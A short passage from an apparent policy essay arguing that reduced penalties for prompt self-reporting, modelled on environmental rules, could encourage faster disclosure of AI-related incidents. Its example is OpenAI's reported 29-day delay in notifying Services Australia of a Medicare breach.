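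The negligence objection is weaker against the environmental policy, because a company can't profit from breaking the rules and gets the reduction only if it reports quickly and fixes the problem. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, so it would have missed a 21-day deadline. Under the December memo, federal agencies could copy much of this policy for penalties they already control.

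Such a policy is less certain to produce many more reports about AI. OpenAI said it had delayed the Medicare notice to finish its investigation, not because it feared a lawsuit. If that is right, a promise of lower penalties would help mainly by giving the company a reason to send its preliminary findings before a fixed deadline.
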